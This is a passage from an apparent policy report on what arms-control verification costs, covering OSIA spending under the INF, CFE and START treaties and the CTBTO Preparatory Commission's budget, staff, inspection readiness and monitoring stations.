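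The Pentagon tried to make the equipment cheaper. *Portal and perimeter monitoring systems (PPMS)* describes prototypes that the defence company Raytheon built from standard commercial parts for possible START sites. Cheaper equipment could reduce the cost of setting up a site, but most of the yearly cost was for people.

Negotiators mostly cut the number of sites instead. Krass says that the first American draft of START had five monitored sites and the final treaty only one, which both sides had since dropped, mainly because of cost. This conflicts with Willford's account that OSIA began START monitoring at both Votkinsk and Pavlohrad in January 1995. In either account, START had far less portal monitoring than the United States first proposed.

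The CFE treaty had no permanent monitoring at factory gates, and cost was not the main reason. The Congressional Budget Office explains that the treaty covered only the area from the Atlantic to the Urals. Western European governments would have had to let foreign inspectors watch their arms factories, risking technical secrets and closer scrutiny of their arms exports, while American and Canadian factories, and Soviet ones east of the Urals, would have been exempt. Many European governments thought this unfair.

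New START also had no portal monitoring. It relied partly on unique identifiers, codes that let inspectors recognise an individual missile wherever they found it. The Congressional Budget Office had already discussed tagging missiles as they left the factory, and expected the tags to be cheap, though the research behind them might not be. CFE's negotiators had also considered special tags but decided they did not need them. OSIA staff told Krass that the serial numbers already stamped on the equipment worked well enough.

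## Costs outside the agency's budget, and forecasts that proved too high

OSIA's budget covered only part of what the inspection treaties cost the United States. For INF, the Congressional Budget Office expected OSIA to pay $35 million to $60 million of the $300 million to $520 million in one-time costs, or about 12 per cent, and $20 million to $45 million of the $35 million to $75 million in yearly costs, or about 60 per cent. The armed services and other agencies paid the rest.

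Most forecasts from the time were higher than later estimates and records of spending, mainly because forecasters expected more inspections and more monitored factories than the final treaties provided for. The spending figures also leave out some costs, which explains part of the gap.

### What other agencies paid for

The table lists the main costs that fell mostly or entirely outside OSIA's budget. The figures for pay, missile destruction, research and satellites come from Krass, and the others come from the Congressional Budget Office.

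| Cost | Size | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Pay of military staff at OSIA | About $30 million a year | Former director's estimate, 1995 |
| Altering a base and rehearsing inspections | $250,000 to $1 million per base | Forecast, 1990 |
| Plans and shrouds (covers for secret equipment) for suspect-site visits | $50,000 to $250,000 per site | Forecast, 1990 |
| Work interrupted by a visit | Up to $1 million at a base, $100,000 to $5 million at a factory | Forecast, 1990 |
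| Communications security near Magna | About $100 million, once | Reported spending |
| Destroying American INF missiles | $128 million, once | Recorded spending |
| Research on cooperative verification, all treaties | $83 million in 1986, $260 million in 1991 | Recorded funding |
| Counterintelligence | Unknown | None |
| Satellites and other intelligence systems, all arms control | About $1 billion a year | Rough guess |

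Military pay is the easiest of these costs to check. Congress found that most of OSIA's staff were military, according to the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*. Govan, the former director, valued their salaries, which were "free" to the agency, at about $30 million a year. That would add 60 per cent to the roughly $50 million inferred for OSIA's 1995 budget.

GAO (1993) asked 12 agencies what they would spend on the CFE treaty in fiscal 1992 to 1994, and they reported about $96 million. GAO then identified almost $39 million more, of which about $34 million was pay for the equivalent of 160 full-time jobs, or roughly $71,000 per job per year. At that rate, Govan's $30 million would pay for about 420 people, or 50 to 70 per cent of OSIA's staff in the mid-1990s, so his estimate looks reasonable.

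Krass thought that hidden costs would typically add a few per cent to the explicit cost of a treaty, but for CFE they added 40 per cent. The proportion may have been even higher for OSIA's own CFE work. GAO attributed $54.4 million of the three-year CFE total to OSIA, or about $18 million a year, while OSIA attributed only $8.6 million to CFE in 1994. The periods differ, but OSIA's figure could understate the cost of its CFE work by half.

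### Why hosting cost more than inspecting

OSIA paid for many of the escorts, but the military services and private companies paid much of the cost of preparing sites. The Congressional Budget Office expected the United States to spend more on receiving Soviet inspectors than on sending its own. The table gives the office's forecasts of American costs, in millions of 1990 dollars a year.

| Activity | Hosting in the United States | Inspecting in the Soviet Union |
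|---|---|---|
| START quota inspections | 5–50 | 2–5 |
| START suspect-site inspections | 1–100 | 1–2 |
| START portal monitoring | 55–135 | 25–75 |
| INF quota inspections | 1–10 | 1–2 |
| INF portal monitoring | 20–30 | 10–20 |

American estimates for START range from $61 million to $285 million a year for hosting inspections and from $28 million to $82 million a year for conducting them. They exclude Moscow's costs for hosting American teams, so the full cost of a visit was higher than either government's share.

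Hosting was expensive mainly because the host had secrets to protect. According to Krass, American officials assumed that most Soviet inspectors were trained intelligence personnel, so base staff had to show them the treaty-limited weapons without revealing anything else. The inspectors also chose the site late, so the United States had to prepare every base they might choose. OSIA rehearsed at all 31 American sites before the first INF inspections, although the Soviet Union could make only 20 quota visits a year.

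Visits also interrupted work, which accounts for almost all of the wide range in the cost estimate for START suspect-site inspections. The Congressional Budget Office expected 10 to 20 such visits a year in each country and estimated that disruption at a factory would cost $100,000 to $5 million per visit. The total therefore ranges from $1 million for 10 visits at the lower cost to $100 million for 20 at the higher cost. Part of this money would compensate private owners for lost output.

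Chemical plants raised the same problem. Krass reports that Congress's Office of Technology Assessment estimated the cost of a chemical weapons inspection at $10,000 to $500,000, depending on the plant, the kind of inspection and how much it disrupted production. The cost would be hardest on small firms, and one suggestion was an insurance fund to spread it across the industry. GAO's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Implementation* (1991) included, among its lessons for future treaties, giving American contractors a chance to respond to proposals that affected their property.

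Portal monitoring needed more Americans at home than abroad. About 30 Americans monitored the Soviet site at Votkinsk at any one time, while the Congressional Budget Office allowed for 50 to 60 at the American site. Escorts had to accompany the Soviet monitors whenever they left their living quarters, translators had to be on duty at all times, and security staff had to protect the monitors and stop them from spying. The host country also built the fences, roads and lodging.

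### Security near Magna, counterintelligence and satellites

The largest hosting cost under INF was for improving communications security around the Magna plant, so that the Soviet monitors living nearby could not collect information unrelated to the treaty. The US government reportedly spent about $100 million on this, nearly all of the $105 million to $110 million that the Congressional Budget Office gave for setting up the Magna site. The same amount could have funded the American team at Votkinsk for about ten years.

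No comparable figure exists for counterintelligence, such as the FBI's work during Soviet visits. Krass writes that the intelligence agencies always refused to estimate how much of their effort went to arms control, but they may have produced estimates for INF. In a letter that the CIA (2011) has since released in part, GAO asked for the documents behind intelligence cost estimates for INF in fiscal 1988 and 1989. Defense officials had told GAO that the Director of Central Intelligence had already submitted them. For CFE, the agency gave GAO no cost data.

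Satellites could cost more than all other arms control work combined, depending on how their cost is counted. Krass assumed that arms control took up at most 10 per cent of the budgets of three intelligence agencies. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs the satellites, spent an estimated $7 billion a year, the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, spent about $3.5 billion, and the Central Imagery Office spent much less. Arms control's share would then be at most about $1 billion a year, roughly as much as he estimated for all other American arms control costs combined, including $400 million of aid to the former Soviet republics. He had no data on how the agencies divided their time.

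The extra cost of using satellites for a treaty was probably much lower, because the United States would have flown them anyway. The INF Treaty, for instance, provided for satellites to examine Russian SS-25 bases only six times a year. The cost would have been much higher if treaties had required new satellites. The Congressional Budget Office estimated the cost of a single KH-11 photographic satellite at $1.25 billion to $1.75 billion, including launch. It calculated that watching the whole planet continuously would take 15 to 32 radar satellites and add $5 billion to $15 billion a year.

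Some senators wanted to buy more satellites when they approved the INF Treaty. The proposed Boren-Cohen initiative would reportedly have raised the number of imaging satellites from two or three to between five and 12. The expansion did not happen. By the mid-1990s, according to Krass, budget cuts were reducing the satellites and their ground stations by almost half.

### INF: a later estimate near the bottom of the range

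In September 1990, more than two years after inspections began, the Congressional Budget Office forecast that the INF Treaty would cost $775 million to $1.55 billion over its 13 years of inspections, including the destruction of American missiles and research on equipment.

Krass compared a narrower version of this forecast, $641 million to $1,216 million for monitoring, with an estimate of $490 million from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that advises the Pentagon. He concluded that the early estimates were much too high. The Congressional Budget Office did not publish the narrower range, but you can get exactly those numbers from its tables by adding 13 years of recurring costs, the cost of setting up both portals, and the cost of baseline inspections at American bases. The range therefore excludes missile destruction and research but includes military pay and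 the $100 million for communications security near Magna.

The Institute's figure may not include communications security or most military pay. Krass describes the later estimates as covering only costs directly attributable to the Army, the Air Force and OSIA, and most of OSIA's military pay was outside its budget. Removing communications security from the forecast leaves $541 million to $1,116 million. If INF work occupied 100 military staff for 13 years at $71,000 each a year, adding their pay would raise the Institute's figure to about $580 million. The number of staff is only illustrative, but the low end of the forecast may have been about right. The high end was still nearly twice the adjusted estimate.

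The $490 million was also partly a forecast, though one based on more experience. The Institute published it in September 1992, when INF inspections had almost nine years left to run.

Portal monitoring was probably the largest source of the difference. The Congressional Budget Office expected it to cost $30 million to $50 million a year for the two sites combined, while GAO later estimated $12.4 million a year. Over 13 years the difference is $229 million to $489 million, although the $12.4 million figure is doubtful for the reasons given earlier.

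The forecast for destroying American missiles was much closer. The office expected $55 million to $135 million, and the Army and Air Force spent $128 million. About 84 per cent of that went on the Pershings, partly because the United States flew every missile stage home from West Germany. This forecast was easier to make because much of the destruction had already taken place when the office published it.

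Estimates of the INF Treaty's savings differed even more. According to Krass, the Congressional Budget Office told the Senate in 1988 that the treaty could save as much as $1.1 billion a year. Senator Jesse Helms challenged this figure and asked GAO for a second estimate, which put the savings at $219 million in fiscal 1988 and $240 million in 1989.

### CFE: spending at the bottom of the range

The CFE Treaty provides the best test of the forecasts, because GAO collected costs from a dozen agencies and added the pay that those agencies had left out. Krass reports totals of $60.2 million in fiscal 1992 and $38.5 million in fiscal 1993. GAO projected $36.2 million for 1994, which brings the three-year cost to about $134 million. The first year was the most expensive because it included most of the cost of transferring and destroying surplus American equipment.

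The Congressional Budget Office had expected one-time costs of $105 million to $780 million and yearly costs of $25 million to $100 million. If all the one-time costs had fallen in the first three years, the three-year total would have been $180 million to $1,080 million. Actual spending was about a quarter below the low end of that range.

However, the two totals cover different things. The forecast included reconnaissance aircraft and flights, some of them for the separate Open Skies Treaty. Without these, the three-year forecast falls to between about $110 million and $810 million. GAO's total included $26 million for equipment transfers and destruction, which had no line in the forecast. Excluding that amount, spending was $108 million, close to the bottom of the adjusted range.

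Even that was more than the treaty strictly required. GAO estimated that three results of the US policy of using every inspection right and meeting every possible obligation added $6 million in the first year, about 16 per cent of fiscal 1993 spending:

- Flying on military aircraft accounted for $3 million of this. OSIA argued that commercial flights would not give much away, but it could not book seats more than 36 hours ahead, which made them impractical.
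- Sending Americans on inspections led by other NATO countries cost $2 million. As a result, American inspectors saw 94 per cent of the equipment that the former Warsaw Pact countries eliminated that year.
- The Defense Department paid a contractor $1 million extra to destroy more than 600 old tanks in Italy two months sooner. It did so to satisfy a reading of the treaty that no other member had put forward and that contradicted the official American one.

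GAO showed that modest changes could have saved $1.8 million of this, less than 5 per cent of a year's spending. The changes were dropping the tank surcharge, sending a quarter fewer Americans on allied teams' inspections of destroyed equipment, and using commercial flights for five more inspections. GAO was more concerned that the committee setting inspection policy did not look at costs, and recommended adding a Defense Department official to the committee's discussions to track costs.

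### START: three forecasts and no final account

Cost estimates for START fell sharply between 1990 and 1992. The table uses figures from the Congressional Budget Office and from Krass, who spread the one-time costs over the treaty's 15 years to get the averages in the last column. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Forecast | One-time costs | Later or total costs | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
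| Congressional Budget Office, 1990 | 410–1,830 | 100–390 a year | 127–512 |
| Senate Foreign Relations Committee, 1992 | 200–1,000 | 1,250–2,050 for 15 years of inspections | 100–200 |
| Institute for Defense Analyses, 1992 | Not separate | 760 for 15 years of verification | 51 |

The Institute counted only verification costs, while the other two forecasts also included the cost of eliminating American weapons. The Senate committee's forecast for inspections alone averages $83 million to $137 million a year, still well above the Institute's $51 million.

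Portal monitoring explains most of the gap between the first forecast and the last. The Congressional Budget Office assumed that four or five factories would be monitored in each country, which would cost the United States $80 million to $210 million a year. Without the portals and the cost of eliminating American weapons, its forecast falls to roughly $25 million to $200 million a year, including a share of the remaining one-time costs. The Institute's $51 million is well within that range.

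Krass had no actual START spending to compare with these figures. Baseline inspections had begun only in March 1995, and he could not even find the cost of dismantling the 41 missile silos, 15 submarines and 230 bombers that the United States had eliminated before the treaty took effect. His own estimate was $50 million to $100 million a year, plus $200 million to $1 billion in one-time costs.

The Congressional Budget Office had expected OSIA to spend at least $60 million a year on START alone. An indirect check on that forecast is OSIA's 1995 projection that its 2001 budget, excluding chemical weapons and Open Skies, would be less than $67 million. By 1995, then, OSIA was planning for START to cost much less than CBO had forecast, although the projected budget excluded most military pay.

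### Why the forecasts ran high

The forecasts were mostly wrong about the number of inspections, and much less wrong about the cost of each one. For CFE, the Congressional Budget Office expected 50 to 200 baseline inspections at American bases. The final treaty set the number as a share of each country's military units and sites. The United States declared 169 of these and had to accept inspections equal to 20 per cent of them, or 33. The following year it had to accept 11, compared with a forecast of 50 to 150 a year.

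The forecasts for American inspections abroad were also too high. The office expected the United States to lead 100 to 300 baseline inspections under CFE and to visit 100 to 200 Soviet bases under START. OSIA carried out 44 inspections under CFE and 73 under START. But the forecast for Soviet visits to American bases during the START baseline period was too low. The office expected 20 to 30, and OSIA escorted 36.

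Procedures also became cheaper, as with CFE's before-and-after checks on tanks and NATO's shared teams. START had fewer monitored factories in the end, and Krass notes that it did not require the United States to destroy any missiles, although the early forecast had allowed for up to 2,000. Nuclear-test monitoring had been forecast to cost $50 million to $100 million a year, assuming two to six Soviet tests, but it never became a large expense because both countries stopped testing.

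The treaties may have looked cheap partly because agencies did not count salaries and hosting. The Congressional Budget Office estimated full economic cost and said that additions to the federal budget should not exceed its ranges, so a budget below the forecast does not prove the forecast wrong. For INF, the missing costs may bring the later estimate up to the bottom of the range.

But they cannot explain all of the difference. The CFE total already includes the $39 million that agencies had left out, the cost of escorts and the cost of preparing American sites, and it was still about $350 million below the middle of the adjusted range. The total excludes the CIA's costs and the cost of interrupted work at bases, but these would have to be very large to close that gap.

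Chemical weapons were the exception, since Krass thought the original forecast had been too low. In 1990 the Congressional Budget Office forecast that the agreement between Washington and Moscow would cost an average of $19.5 million to $92 million a year over ten years, excluding the destruction of the weapons. By 1994, according to Krass, GAO was projecting about $120 million a year. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because GAO's included some aid to Russia and contributions to a new international inspectorate.

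## The CTBTO Preparatory Commission's budget, staff and standby inspection team

The CTBTO Preparatory Commission has a budget of about $149 million a year at market exchange rates and about 325 staff. Nearly a third of the staff work in its data centre, and a tenth prepare for on-site inspections that no state can yet request. The budget is closer to the full cost of the work than OSIA's was, because the Commission pays its own staff and buys most of its own equipment. It still leaves out the equipment and experts that member states donate, and what host countries pay to run some of the stations.

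### A budget in two currencies

The Commission's official budget is $139.3 million a year for 2025 and 2026. According to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the 2025 budget consists of $81.5 million and €57.8 million, which the Commission adds together as if one euro were worth one dollar. Budgeting in both currencies protects the Commission from exchange-rate swings, but the total understates the budget in dollars whenever the euro is worth more than the dollar.

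The CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) uses a rate of €0.856 to the dollar for July 2025. At that rate, the 2025 budget is:

$81.5 million + (€57.8 million ÷ 0.856) = $149.0 million

The official figure therefore understates the dollar cost by $9.7 million, or about 7 per cent. The 2026 budget, which has a slightly larger share in euros, comes to $149.2 million at the same rate. Each cent the euro gains against the dollar adds almost $600,000 to the dollar cost.

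The Commission spent $158.0 million in 2025, $18.6 million more than the official budget. Of this, $122.5 million came from the General Fund, which covers ordinary running costs. The Capital Investment Fund, which pays for installing and upgrading stations, provided $23.5 million, and multiyear funds provided $11.9 million. Both can carry money over between years, so the spending can include money that members approved earlier. The total also includes part of a surplus from 2022 and 2023.

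The General Fund ended the year with $5.3 million unused, so the Commission did not overspend its running budget. If the accounts converted euros at roughly the July rate, exchange rates explain $9.7 million of the $18.6 million difference, and the other $8.9 million is the net amount drawn from earlier years.

### Growth since 1997

The Provisional Technical Secretariat started work in March 1997. By the end of 2025 its budgets had totalled $3.15 billion, an average of $108 million a year, with euros converted at the July 2025 rate. About 80 per cent went to verification, including $558 million for the Capital Investment Fund.

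American contributions give a rough idea of how the budget changed in between. According to the Arms Control Association's *CTBTO Funds Rebound in Bush Budget* (2006), the Commission asked the United States for $22 million for fiscal 2006, and American payments made up nearly a quarter of the budget. The association's *CTBTO Funding Included in State FY 2018 Budget Request* gives the full American contribution for fiscal 2018 as $31.0 million. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation puts the American share in 2016 at 22 per cent.

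| Year | Budget | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1997–2025 | $108 million a year on average | Total budgets, at the July 2025 exchange rate |
| 2006 | $88 million to $100 million | Inferred from the US bill, at a share of 22 to 25 per cent |
| 2018 | About $141 million | Inferred from the US bill, at a share of 22 per cent |
| 2025 | $149.0 million | Approved budget, at the July 2025 exchange rate |
| 2026 | $149.2 million | Approved budget, at the July 2025 exchange rate |

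If the inferred figures are about right, most of the growth came before 2018. The budget has since risen by about 6 per cent, while American consumer prices have risen by more than a quarter, so the Commission can buy less than it could in 2018.

### What the staff do

The secretariat had 325 people on fixed-term contracts at the end of 2025, up from 312 a year earlier. The CTBTO's background document gives 340 for July 2025, possibly because that figure includes people on other kinds of contract. In the table, professional staff include managers, and general service staff do clerical and technical support work.

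| Field of work | Professional | General service | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Data Centre | 88 | 15 | 103 | 32% |
| Monitoring stations | 47 | 31 | 78 | 24% |
| On-site inspection | 25 | 8 | 33 | 10% |
| Quality management | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1% |
| Administration, law and other support | 57 | 50 | 107 | 33% |
| All staff | 221 | 104 | 325 | 100% |

The secretariat has about one support post for every two in verification. The Division of Administration employs 45 of the 107 support staff. Another 37 work on legal and external relations, which includes negotiating agreements with the 89 countries that host stations or laboratories and persuading more states to ratify the treaty. The rest work in human resources, internal audit and the executive secretary's office.

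Support accounts for a third of the staff but only about a fifth of spending since 1997, because much of the verification budget goes to suppliers and contractors. The Commission committed $96.0 million to purchases and contracts in 2025, equal to about 60 per cent of that year's spending. Local operators look after many of the stations under such contracts, so the 78 people in the stations division supervise a much larger workforce that is not counted in the staff table.

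### Inside the data centre

Stations send their measurements to Vienna almost as soon as they make them, over a network of satellite, mobile and land links. In 2025 it carried an average of 36 gigabytes a day, little enough for one ordinary computer to store. The data centre needs 103 people mainly because it is hard to work out what caused the signals.

Software first groups the signals that came from the same event. Waves from an earthquake or explosion reach each station at a different time, so the arrival times show when and where the event happened. Analysts then check and correct the software's list of events and publish it as the Reviewed Event Bulletin. In 2025 the members' technical working group approved a machine-learning program called NET-VISA to produce the first draft of that list. It uses Bayesian statistics to find the set of events that best explains the signals from the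 whole network. A better draft should leave analysts less to correct, but they still have to review it.

Analysing radioactive samples requires different skills. Analysts look for substances that a nuclear explosion would produce, and use weather data to estimate where the air carrying them came from. Nuclear reactors and medical isotope factories release some of the same xenon gases, so the centre also has to know the normal levels in each region. In 2025 the Commission was running three transportable detectors in Japan to measure these background levels.

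The centre leaves member states to judge whether an event was a nuclear test. Many need help to do so, and the secretariat provides software, equipment and courses. About 560 people attended its 24 training events in 2025, and it installed analysis equipment in ten countries.

The centre also needs people to maintain and replace its software, because most of it was written specially for the treaty. It has been rebuilding its software for seismic and sound data since December 2018, starting from programs that the US government donated. Local operators can maintain stations, but they can do little of this software work.

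### An inspection team in reserve

Once the treaty is in force, a member state could request an on-site inspection if diplomacy had failed to explain a suspicious event, and the new organisation's Executive Council would have to approve it. The organisation would have six days from receiving the request to get its team and an estimated 150 tonnes of equipment to the country (CTBTO, 2023). Up to 40 inspectors would then search an area of 1,000 square kilometres (Labak, Spring and colleagues, 2016). An INF inspection team was smaller, with ten people, and had a diagram showing where the missiles were.

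The On-Site Inspection Division has 33 staff, too few to fill a full inspection team of 40, and they also have to plan, train and look after the equipment. For inspectors, it relies on experts nominated by member states, whom the Commission calls surrogate inspectors because they cannot become real ones until the treaty takes effect. At the end of 2025 it had 140 on its roster and another 96 in training, from 74 states, or about six people for every place on a team. That many seems necessary, since each team needs a particular mix of skills and some people will not be free to leave within days.

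Surrogate inspectors also have to keep their knowledge up to date. In late 2025 the division suspended everyone's roster status until they passed two timed tests. It also ran small courses that year. In one, 28 people practised supporting a team in the field, and in another, 13 future team leaders worked on the reports the treaty requires and on negotiating with the inspected state.

The Commission stores and tests equipment at a centre in Seibersdorf, Austria. It has to keep improving and replacing this equipment, even though none has ever been used in a real inspection. In 2025 the Commission received two sets of generators and five containers designed for cargo aircraft, and upgraded the recording equipment for the team's first flight over a site. A contractor also began work on a new instrument for measuring argon-37, a radioactive gas that an underground nuclear explosion creates in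 the surrounding rock.

### The exercises in Jordan and Namibia

The Commission has held three full-scale rehearsals, in Kazakhstan in 2008, Jordan in 2014 and Namibia in 2026. The treaty allows inspectors 17 techniques, ranging from photography to drilling. *On-Site Inspection Integrated Field Exercise in 2026 (IFE26)*, by Summers and Bramnik, shows that the Commission can now use more of them. The team in Kazakhstan used nine at least partly, and the team in Jordan used 15. For Namibia, 14 were fully available and three partly, including drilling, which was still only a concept.

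| | Jordan, 2014 | Namibia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Five weeks | About six weeks |
| People taking part | 200 to 250 | About 250 |
| Equipment | 150 tonnes | About 150 tonnes |
| Search area | Nearly 1,000 sq km | About 900 sq km |
| Reported cost | $10.3 million, possibly excluding $10 million in kind | N$150 million, or roughly $8 million to $10 million |

In the exercise in Jordan, the organisers imagined that the treaty had been in force for six months when monitoring stations detected suspicious seismic waves and radioactive gas. A team of 40 flew over the area, set up seismic sensors and measured radiation, which helped it choose more than 20 smaller areas to examine closely. In one, it found radioactive traces and geological signs of a recent underground explosion, according to the CTBTO's *Largest-ever CTBT on-site inspection exercise concludes successfully* (2014).

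The exercise was too favourable a test to support the conclusion of Lassina Zerbo, then the Commission's executive secretary, that it was "absolutely hopeless" to try to hide a nuclear explosion. The organisers had four years to prepare, Jordan was a willing host, and the search area contained evidence to find. John Walker, who led the evaluation, judged more modestly that the exercise had succeeded on its own terms and improved on the one in Kazakhstan.

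The cost of the Jordan exercise is uncertain because the accounts treat in-kind contributions differently. The CTBTO (2011) announced that member states had endorsed a budget of $10.3 million. Kimball (2014), in *CTBTO Conducts Major Field Exercise*, gives the same amount but says it included in-kind contributions from nine states and the European Union. The CTBTO's *Largest-ever CTBT on-site inspection exercise begins in Jordan* (2014) puts the in-kind contributions alone at $10 million, while its *High-level group observes IFE14’s field activities* (2014) gives a total cost of about $10 million.

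The $10.3 million was most likely the cash budget and excluded the donated equipment, since members endorsed it three years before the exercise. The full economic cost would then have been about $20 million, although some of the equipment remained useful afterwards.

The Namibia exercise was planned for Sri Lanka in 2025, but Sri Lanka told the Commission that February that it could no longer host, so the Commission postponed and moved it. Sri Lanka's Ministry of Defence (2025) had expected visitors to bring in more than €10 million. Hartman (2026), in *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo*, puts the Namibian exercise at N$150 million, or $8 million to $10 million at 15 to 19 Namibian dollars per US dollar. Both figures suggest a cost similar to the cash budget for Jordan, before adjusting for 12 years of inflation.

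Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) gives the exercise's dates as 10 October to 20 November. The teams were based in the coastal town of Swakopmund and searched desert that includes uranium-rich ground, which makes radiation readings harder to interpret. The organisers supplied artificial data and used no nuclear material or explosives, according to Namib Times' *Nuclear Monitoring Exercise Puts Erongo in Global Spotlight* (2026). A full assessment will probably take months, because the Commission and its members set aside a year to study the lessons from the exercise in Jordan.

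Summers and Bramnik expected secretariat staff to make up 32 per cent of the participants, or about 80 people. That is more than twice as many people as work in the On-Site Inspection Division, so a full inspection would probably take dozens of people away from the Commission's other work.

### The price of staying ready

The Commission's accounts give a rough idea of what it costs to keep this challenge inspection ready. Subtracting the $96.0 million of purchases and contracts from the $158.0 million spent in 2025 leaves $62.0 million for pay, travel and other internal costs, or about $190,000 per staff member. This is approximate because the Commission may pay for some of the 2025 contracts in later years.

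At that rate, the inspection division's 33 people cost $6.3 million a year. Their share of support staff, about 16 people, adds $3.1 million. The three exercises were nine years apart on average, so an exercise costing $10 million to $20 million adds $1.1 million to $2.2 million a year. The total, excluding equipment and training courses, is roughly $11 million a year, or 7 per cent of the budget at market rates.

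Most of this is the cost of employing people between exercises. If the treaty enters into force, any real inspections states request would be an additional cost.

### Unpaid contributions and the American share

By the end of December 2025, members had paid 84.3 per cent of the dollar part of their assessed contributions for the year and 83.5 per cent of the euro part, down from 95.4 and 93.4 per cent a year earlier. Only 104 of the 187 members had paid in full. Assuming the Commission billed its members for the whole budget, they still owed about $24 million for the year at market exchange rates, more than twice the estimated annual cost of keeping inspections ready. Members may still pay some of this late.

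In November 2025 the members agreed to hold the budget for 2026 and 2027 at its existing level, without adjusting for inflation. They had disagreed widely about its size, according to *Philippines Lauded for Its Leadership in Passing the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* (2025), and some wanted to cut overheads without affecting training or station maintenance. The freeze was easier to manage because members gave up their claim to $12.4 million of the $26.1 million surplus from 2022 and 2023. Most of that will go towards keeping the stations working, but it is one-time money and cannot cover rising costs for long.

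The Commission's funding is particularly vulnerable to decisions in Washington. If the American share of the budget is still about 22 per cent, the United States was billed about $33 million for 2025 at market exchange rates. In 2001 the Bush administration decided to stop paying for on-site inspection work, and for fiscal 2006 Congress provided only $14.4 million of the $22 million requested. Members of Congress later introduced bills to end all American funding except for the monitoring stations.

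At other times the United States has paid more than it owed. It contributed in kind to the Jordan exercise, a rehearsal for on-site inspection. The CTBTO's *Large voluntary contribution by the United States* describes a pledge of up to $25.5 million to rebuild an underwater listening station in the French Southern Territories, made weeks after an in-kind pledge worth $8.9 million. The first Trump administration requested the full assessed contribution for fiscal 2018.

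The United States owed 22 per cent of members' contributions for 2025, so if it had paid nothing, the Commission could have collected at most 78 per cent. The Commission collected about 84 per cent, so the United States must have paid at least a quarter of what it owed, and more if other members fell short. American arrears could still account for most of the missing money.

The pressure continued in 2026. In August, The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) described funding problems as a threat to the monitoring. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reported that by November the international chemical weapons inspectorate in The Hague was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because of unpaid American contributions, and might have to pause its work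 on destroying banned munitions in Syria.

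## What the monitoring stations cost to build, run and replace

Since 1997 the CTBTO Preparatory Commission has budgeted about $558 million to install and upgrade its monitoring stations, or almost $2 million for each one installed. It now has to replace much of that equipment. At an underwater listening station, for example, the electronics last about five years and the buildings about 20. The capital cost of a sensor network therefore recurs every decade or two. By mid-2026 the member states had still not agreed how to pay for the replacements.

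### How much of the network exists

At the end of 2025, CTBTO had certified 293 of the 321 stations planned for the International Monitoring System and installed another eight.

| Type of station | Planned | Certified | Installed, not certified | Not yet installed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 50 | 45 | 1 | 4 |
| Auxiliary seismic | 120 | 110 | 7 | 3 |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
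| Infrasound | 60 | 54 | 0 | 6 |
| Radionuclide | 80 | 73 | 0 | 7 |
| All stations | 321 | 293 | 8 | 20 |

Primary seismic stations send data continuously, and auxiliary ones send it only on request from the data centre. Some of these stations already belonged to a national earthquake network, which kept the cost down. An infrasound station has several sensors spread over a wide area, with hoses to reduce wind noise. Of the 80 radionuclide stations, 40 will detect xenon gas as well as particles. Their detectors need regular calibration, and the manufacturers often send engineers to service them.

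Six of the eleven hydroacoustic stations use hydrophones (underwater microphones) on long cables. The other five use seismometers on small, steep islands, where sound from the ocean turns into vibrations in the rock. The seismometer stations are much cheaper but not as good at identifying explosions.

### Building a station

The Commission begins work on each station with a site survey. CTBTO's *Report of Working Group B to the Second Session* (1997) lists 55 surveys planned for the first year. The Commission also tries to negotiate an agreement with the host government that exempts its equipment from taxes and customs duties. Of the 89 host countries, 50 have signed one, and 42 of these agreements are in force. Where no agreement is in force, a spare part can get stuck at the border while the station stays out of action.

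Getting to the site can be harder than building the station. According to CTBTO's *US nears IMS completion with Antarctic infrasound station*, ten people sailed to Palmer Station in early 2026 on a 24-metre yacht. They lived on board for 20 days and carried the equipment, including more than 700 kilograms of batteries, by hand to four sites. The station began sending data almost three decades after the treaty's negotiators fixed its coordinates.

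Before certifying a station, the Commission checks that it meets the technical requirements and can send data reliably to Vienna. In 2025 the communications network was available 96.6 per cent of the time, below its target of 99.5 per cent. Power cuts and maintenance at some stations caused most of the shortfall. Excluding those stations, availability was 99.6 per cent, so the stations' power supplies were a bigger problem than the data links.

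### What construction cost

Construction costs vary widely. The Commission's 1997 budget allowed $6 million for 18 seismic stations, some of which already existed and only needed upgrading. CTBTO's *Braving the storms* puts the hydrophone station at Wake Island in the Pacific at $18 million, of which the US Air Force paid $3 million. In 2010, a tsunami destroyed another hydrophone station, on Chile's Robinson Crusoe Island. According to CTBTO's *Welcome back HA03*, rebuilding it took four years and more than $20 million.

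| Station or group | Cost | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| 18 seismic stations, 1997 | About $0.3 million each | Budget, including upgrades of existing stations |
| All 301 installed stations, 1997–2025 | About $1.9 million each | Average capital budget, including later upgrades |
| Wake Island hydrophones, 2007 | $18 million | Reported total |
| Robinson Crusoe Island hydrophones, 2014 | Over $20 million | Reported total for rebuilding |

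The six hydrophone stations raise the average cost considerably. If each cost $18 million to build, and the same capital budget paid $20 million for the Chilean rebuild, they took about $128 million, or 23 per cent of that budget, although they make up only 2 per cent of the stations. The other 295 stations would then average about $1.5 million each, including upgrades.

The first planners expected to spend much less on capital. In 1997 they estimated that the whole verification system, including the data centre and inspection equipment, needed another $130 million to $140 million of investment. The Commission has since budgeted about four times as much for the stations alone. American consumer prices have roughly doubled since 1997, which explains at most half of the difference. Part of the rest is for replacing and upgrading stations, which the planners may not have counted.

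So far, their forecast of running costs has been too high. They expected a fully operational system to cost $50 million a year to run, plus $30 million to $40 million for staff, a total of roughly $160 million to $180 million in today's prices. The verification share of the Commission's 2025 budget, including capital spending, is about $119 million at market exchange rates, but the network is still incomplete and the treaty is not in force.

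CTBTO's *Fifth workshop IMS operation and maintenance* (2015) gives a larger figure for total investment, over $1 billion by 2015. That total presumably includes more than station construction.

### Running and repairing the stations

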